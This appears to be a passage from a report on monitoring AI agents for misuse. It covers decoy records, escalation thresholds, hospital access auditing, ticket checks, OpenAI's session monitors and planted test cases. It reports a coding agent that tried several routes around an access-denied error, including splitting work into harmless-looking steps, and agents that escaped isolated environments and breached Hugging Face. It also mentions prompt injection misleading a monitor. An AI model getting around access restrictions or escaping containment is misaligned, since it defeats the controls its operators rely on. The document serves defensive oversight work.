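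Decoys can catch smaller amounts of misuse. Suppose the company adds 100 invented customers to a database of 200,000 real ones, and no ticket ever concerns them. The support agent opens about 6,200 records a week without cause. If it picks them at random, it will open about three decoys a week on average, with about a 95% chance of opening at least one. If the company waits for a second decoy read before escalating, the chance of escalation that week falls to 82%, but one stray lookup no longer triggers it.

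Ticket work should almost never set off a decoy, but a clean-up that reads 3,400 records would open one or two, so the company has to exclude the decoys from clean-ups or expect the alarm. It also has to keep the invented customers out of mailings and sales figures. Decoys are of little use against someone who wants particular people's records. The branch manager who sold account details looked up 25 real, named customers, so he would not have opened a decoy or come near a cap.

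### Strict limits at the same workload

A company can also let any channel escalate a case alone but set a stricter limit on each. The earlier worked case had five channels, each with a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.02, and the two-signal rule flagged about four clean agents per 1,000. A one-signal rule produces the same number of false alarms if each channel's rate, q, satisfies

1 − (1 − q)^5 = 0.0038

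This gives a q of about 0.00077, or one false alarm per channel in about 1,300 weeks.

The effect on recall depends on how the scores vary. Suppose a clean channel's weekly score follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A false-alarm rate of 0.02 corresponds to a limit of 2.05. The detectors in the worked case caught 80% of misuse on a channel, so misuse raises the average score to about 2.90. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.00077 raises the limit to 3.17, and only 39% of misuse scores that high.

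The company can run both rules and allot each about half of the false alarms its investigators can handle. In the last row of the table, a case escalates if one channel scores above 3.36 or two channels score above 2.20.

| Rule | Clean agents flagged per 1,000 | Caught, misuse on one channel | Caught, misuse on two channels | Caught, misuse on three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels above 2.05 | 4 | 6% | 66% | 90% |
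| One channel above 3.17 | 4 | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| One above 3.36, or two above 2.20 | 4 | 34% | 74% | 91% |

The strict one-signal rule catches over six times as much single-channel misuse as the two-signal rule, but its detection rate for misuse across three channels is 12 percentage points lower. If a faulty update affects 50 of 1,000 agents and each affected agent misuses one channel, the one-signal rule sends investigators about 23 cases, 20 of them real. The two-signal rule would send them seven, three of them real. The average wait before a single-channel case reaches an investigator falls from 16 weeks to two and a half, again assuming that alarms are independent from week to week.

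The combined rule does better than the two-signal rule in every column. The two-signal rule only counts scores above its limit, so it treats a 6 the same as a 2.1 and ignores strong evidence on a single channel. Raising that limit from 2.05 to 2.20 loses few real cases and prevents enough false alarms to offset those added by a single-signal rule. On these assumptions, a company that already has a two-signal rule can add a single-signal one without giving its investigators more work.

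The assumptions matter most for the strict limit. A clean channel should exceed 3.36 about once in 2,600 weeks, so a company with 100 agents would expect this about once every six months on any given channel. That is too few events to set a limit from. Backups and clean-ups also produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve would. If clean channels exceeded the limit ten times as often as predicted, the single-signal half of the rule would flag about 19 clean agents per 1,000 instead of two. A sensible approach is to start with a higher limit and lower it as the company learns how often clean agents exceed it.

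These recall figures are for fairly mild misuse. The support agent's 1,286 reads are about 22 standard deviations above its daily baseline, so they would exceed any of these limits on the first day.

If an agent's credentials open only one system, the company can catch even more misuse by dropping the other four channels, which can add only false alarms. The remaining channel can then use the whole allowance of four false alarms per 1,000. This permits a limit of 2.67, which catches 59% of the same mild misuse.

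### Hospitals that look for a reason

Even a strict limit catches only unusual scores, and the branch manager's two lookups a week were not unusual. Hospitals have a similar problem, since thousands of employees can open patients' records and a curious employee may open only a few. Nearly all electronic health record systems keep a log of who opened what, when and from where, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*.

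In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) explain why hospitals rely on this log instead of restricting access tightly. Residents and medical students may change departments every week, and wrongly refusing access could interfere with a patient's care. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a record than need to. At the time, auditors mostly examined the log after a complaint or watched the records of famous patients.

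Fabbri and LeFevre instead search the rest of the hospital's database for a reason for every access to a patient's record. They use explanation templates, which are database queries that look for a path from the patient to the person who opened the record. If Dr Dave opens Alice's record, for example, the queries look for a path from Alice to Dr Dave.

| What the database holds | Does it explain the access? |
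|---|---|
| Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave | Yes, the appointment connects them |
| Alice had an appointment with Dr Mike, who works in Dr Dave's department | Yes, by a longer path |
| Alice had an appointment with someone who has no recorded link to Dr Dave | No, the path never reaches Dr Dave |

The answer is always yes or no, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret a score. Administrators could write the templates by hand, but few know every legitimate reason for opening a record. The researchers' software instead builds paths one link at a time and drops any that account for too few of the accesses in the log. An administrator reviews the remaining templates before using them.

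Hospital databases often omit the link that would explain an innocent access. An appointment usually lists the doctor but not the nurse who also sees the patient, and in the researchers' data the two had different department codes. The researchers therefore inferred working groups from the access log. Each record that two people have both opened adds 1/n² to the strength of their connection, where n is the number of people who opened it. A record that only those two opened adds 1/4, and one that ten people opened adds 1/100. Some of the resulting groups matched real ones, such as the cancer centre and the psychiatric service.

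The researchers tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 users accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. The templates explained more than 94% of the accesses. Short explanations were the most precise, but longer ones, including those that used the inferred groups, covered more of the legitimate accesses.

The 94% measures how much innocent activity an auditor can set aside, not how much misuse the method catches. The remaining 6% could still amount to 270,000 accesses a week, or about 22 per user, which is far too many to investigate one at a time. Some templates are also too broad. One of the researchers' examples counts an access as explained if the same person has opened the record before, so after an employee opened a record once without a reason, every later access would count as explained.

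### Tickets in place of appointments

For the support agent, a ticket serves the same purpose as an appointment. The shortest template links the customer whose record the agent opened to the ticket, and the ticket to the session in which the agent was working on it.

In the earlier example, eight of the agent's 400 daily reads normally had no matching ticket, because some customers have duplicate accounts or share a household. If the company already keeps a list of those links, two more templates might account for six of the eight. If the remaining unexplained reads average two a day and occur independently, chance alone would produce eight or more in a day about once in two and a half years, so eight is a reasonable escalation threshold. The support agent's extra reads would reach that threshold in under 15 minutes, whereas they took 15 hours to reach the cap of 800.

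An agent that opened as few records as the branch manager would still stay under the limit. But over three months, its 25 improper reads would be among about 200 unexplained ones, few enough for an auditor to check in a few days. Without the templates, the auditor would have to find the same 25 among more than 36,000 reads.

Agents make this kind of auditing easier in one respect. Fabbri and LeFevre rejected asking employees to enter a reason for each access because it would burden them too much. An agent can send a ticket number with every request with almost no extra work, and the database can check that the ticket belongs to the customer whose record it requested before returning the record.

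Using the inferred working groups for agents would be a mistake, though, and each copy of an agent should need its own ticket to explain a read. If the company runs twenty copies of the support agent and treats them as colleagues, one copy's ticket would explain another copy's read. With each copy handling 400 tickets a day, any one of them could open the records of 8,000 customers a day without leaving an unexplained read.

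The company should also accept a reason only from a record that the agent cannot change. If the support agent can create tickets or change which customer a ticket is attached to, the ticket is not independent evidence. Clean-up work needs its own record, such as a list of duplicate accounts that a person approves before the job begins.

### A monitor that reads whole sessions

A coding agent's task is often too vague for such a check, because "fix the failing test" could justify opening almost any file. OpenAI has another model read the agent's whole session and judge whether its behaviour fits what the user wanted. The session record is a single channel, but it contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, so a signal from it is based on far more context than a count of reads.

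IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as it worked in March. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. It had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, was not monitored.

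No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is roughly seven alerts a day, or no more than about one session in 10,000, so a small team could review them all without requiring a second signal.

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but employees can report only what they notice. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

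One incident shows why it helps to read the whole session. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted method. In one attempt, it split the work into steps that each looked harmless. A detector that scored each step alone might have flagged nothing. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

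By October the system had grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response:

- activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity
- a model-based reviewer
- an investigative agent
- automated investigation

OpenAI now monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). It also monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The investigative agents examine system records as well as transcripts. If the layers run in numerical order, OpenAI follows the sequence that Hanley and colleagues recommended for theft by email, and looks for corroboration after the first flag instead of requiring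 it beforehand.

OpenAI tested the new system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The company says the system could have warned the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a live case from September, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in the Hugging Face incident. In the September case, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the version that OpenAI was running on and before 21 July.

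A company could use a similar monitor for the support agent, whose 400 daily sessions are short. The monitor would read each ticket and judge whether the records the agent opened were relevant to it. But it would also read the customer's message, so an instruction planted there might mislead the monitor as well as the agent. A monitor based on the same model could also share the agent's faults. The ticket check uses only the customer's account number, so it has neither weakness, and the company has good reason to keep it even if it adds the monitor.

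### Planting harmless test cases

A test on a copy of the database can show how well the detectors and the escalation rule work, but not whether an analyst opens the case. To test that, the company can plant harmless cases in the live system. A script uses the support agent's identity to open the records of invented customers. To add a second channel, the script also saves those records to a file on a shared drive. To add a third, it emails the file to an outside address that the company controls. No real customer's data leaves the database.

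The invented customers must differ from the decoys, or the decoy detector will catch every test. The company should also leave the planted reads out of the agent's baseline, and somebody in charge needs to know about the test so that a colleague doesn't mistake it for real misuse and shut down the agent.

Charnock and colleagues want independent assessors to check both whether monitors raise flags and whether staff escalate and review them properly. The company's own test should also follow each case through escalation and review. The table shows what the test might record for the combined rule. The signal and escalation counts come from the earlier calculation, and the last column is invented.

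| Channels touched | Cases planted | At least one signal above the lower limit | Escalated | Opened by an analyst within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 39 | 17 | 15 |
| Two | 50 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| Three | 50 | 49 | 46 | 41 |

In the first row, the detectors flagged 22 cases that the rule did not escalate, compared with only three in the last row. If the company recorded only the total, it would see that 100 of 150 cases were escalated and would probably not suspect that only about a third of the single-channel cases were.

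Fifty cases are enough to distinguish a recall of 6% from one of 39%, but not to distinguish 78% from 90% reliably. The company can compare the old and new rules more precisely by running both on the same logs, since any difference then comes from the rules and not from the cases. Estimating the false-alarm rate takes more data. If four of 1,000 clean agent-weeks escalate, the true rate could be from about one to ten per 1,000.

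The test should also include innocent work that looks suspicious. Kausar and colleagues included 300 harmless messages, about subjects such as approved remote access and emergency maintenance, in a set of 2,000 invented workplace emails. They also grouped the messages by template so they could test a classifier on templates it had not seen in training. A company can do the same by using some of its test scripts to adjust its escalation thresholds and others to measure recall. It should repeat the test after every model update.

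### When to block an action first

Software can also act on an early alert immediately and send the case to an investigator only when stronger evidence confirms it. Kausar and colleagues advised this for high-risk actions because their gated system was slow to confirm insiders.

With the original limits, a single signal flags 96 clean agents per 1,000 every week, so the response to an early alert has to let a clean agent keep working. For the support agent, the company could limit it to one customer per ticket while waiting for confirmation. That would delay only the few tickets that involve duplicate accounts or households, and it would stop nearly all of the misuse.

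A stronger response, such as suspending the agent, needs more justification. Let p be the probability that a flagged case is real misuse, L the harm that blocking would prevent and C the cost of blocking an innocent agent. Blocking is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If one agent in 1,000 is misused in a given week and the misuse involves one channel, the strict one-signal rule has a precision of about 9%. It would stop about ten agents that weren't misused for each one that was, so a correct stop would have to prevent more than ten times the harm that a mistaken stop causes. Suspending the support agent for a day leaves 400 customers without an answer, which is hard to justify at that precision if the agent has only read records. Holding an email with 500 customers' details attached delays one message, and the company can't recall the details once they have been sent. It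 should therefore hold the email until someone has looked at it, even at a precision of 9%.

Blocking works only if the check runs before the action. OpenAI's March system reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could not block anything, though the company said faster reviews might eventually allow checks beforehand. The ticket check is quick enough to run before every read. Hospitals have good reason to let a doctor open a record first and explain later, but a customer with a billing question can usually wait.

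A refusal may also lead an agent to look for another way to finish its task, as the coding agent did after its access error. The company should treat each refusal as a signal and limit how many an agent can receive. For example, the software could end a session after the third refusal and pass the ticket to Dana.
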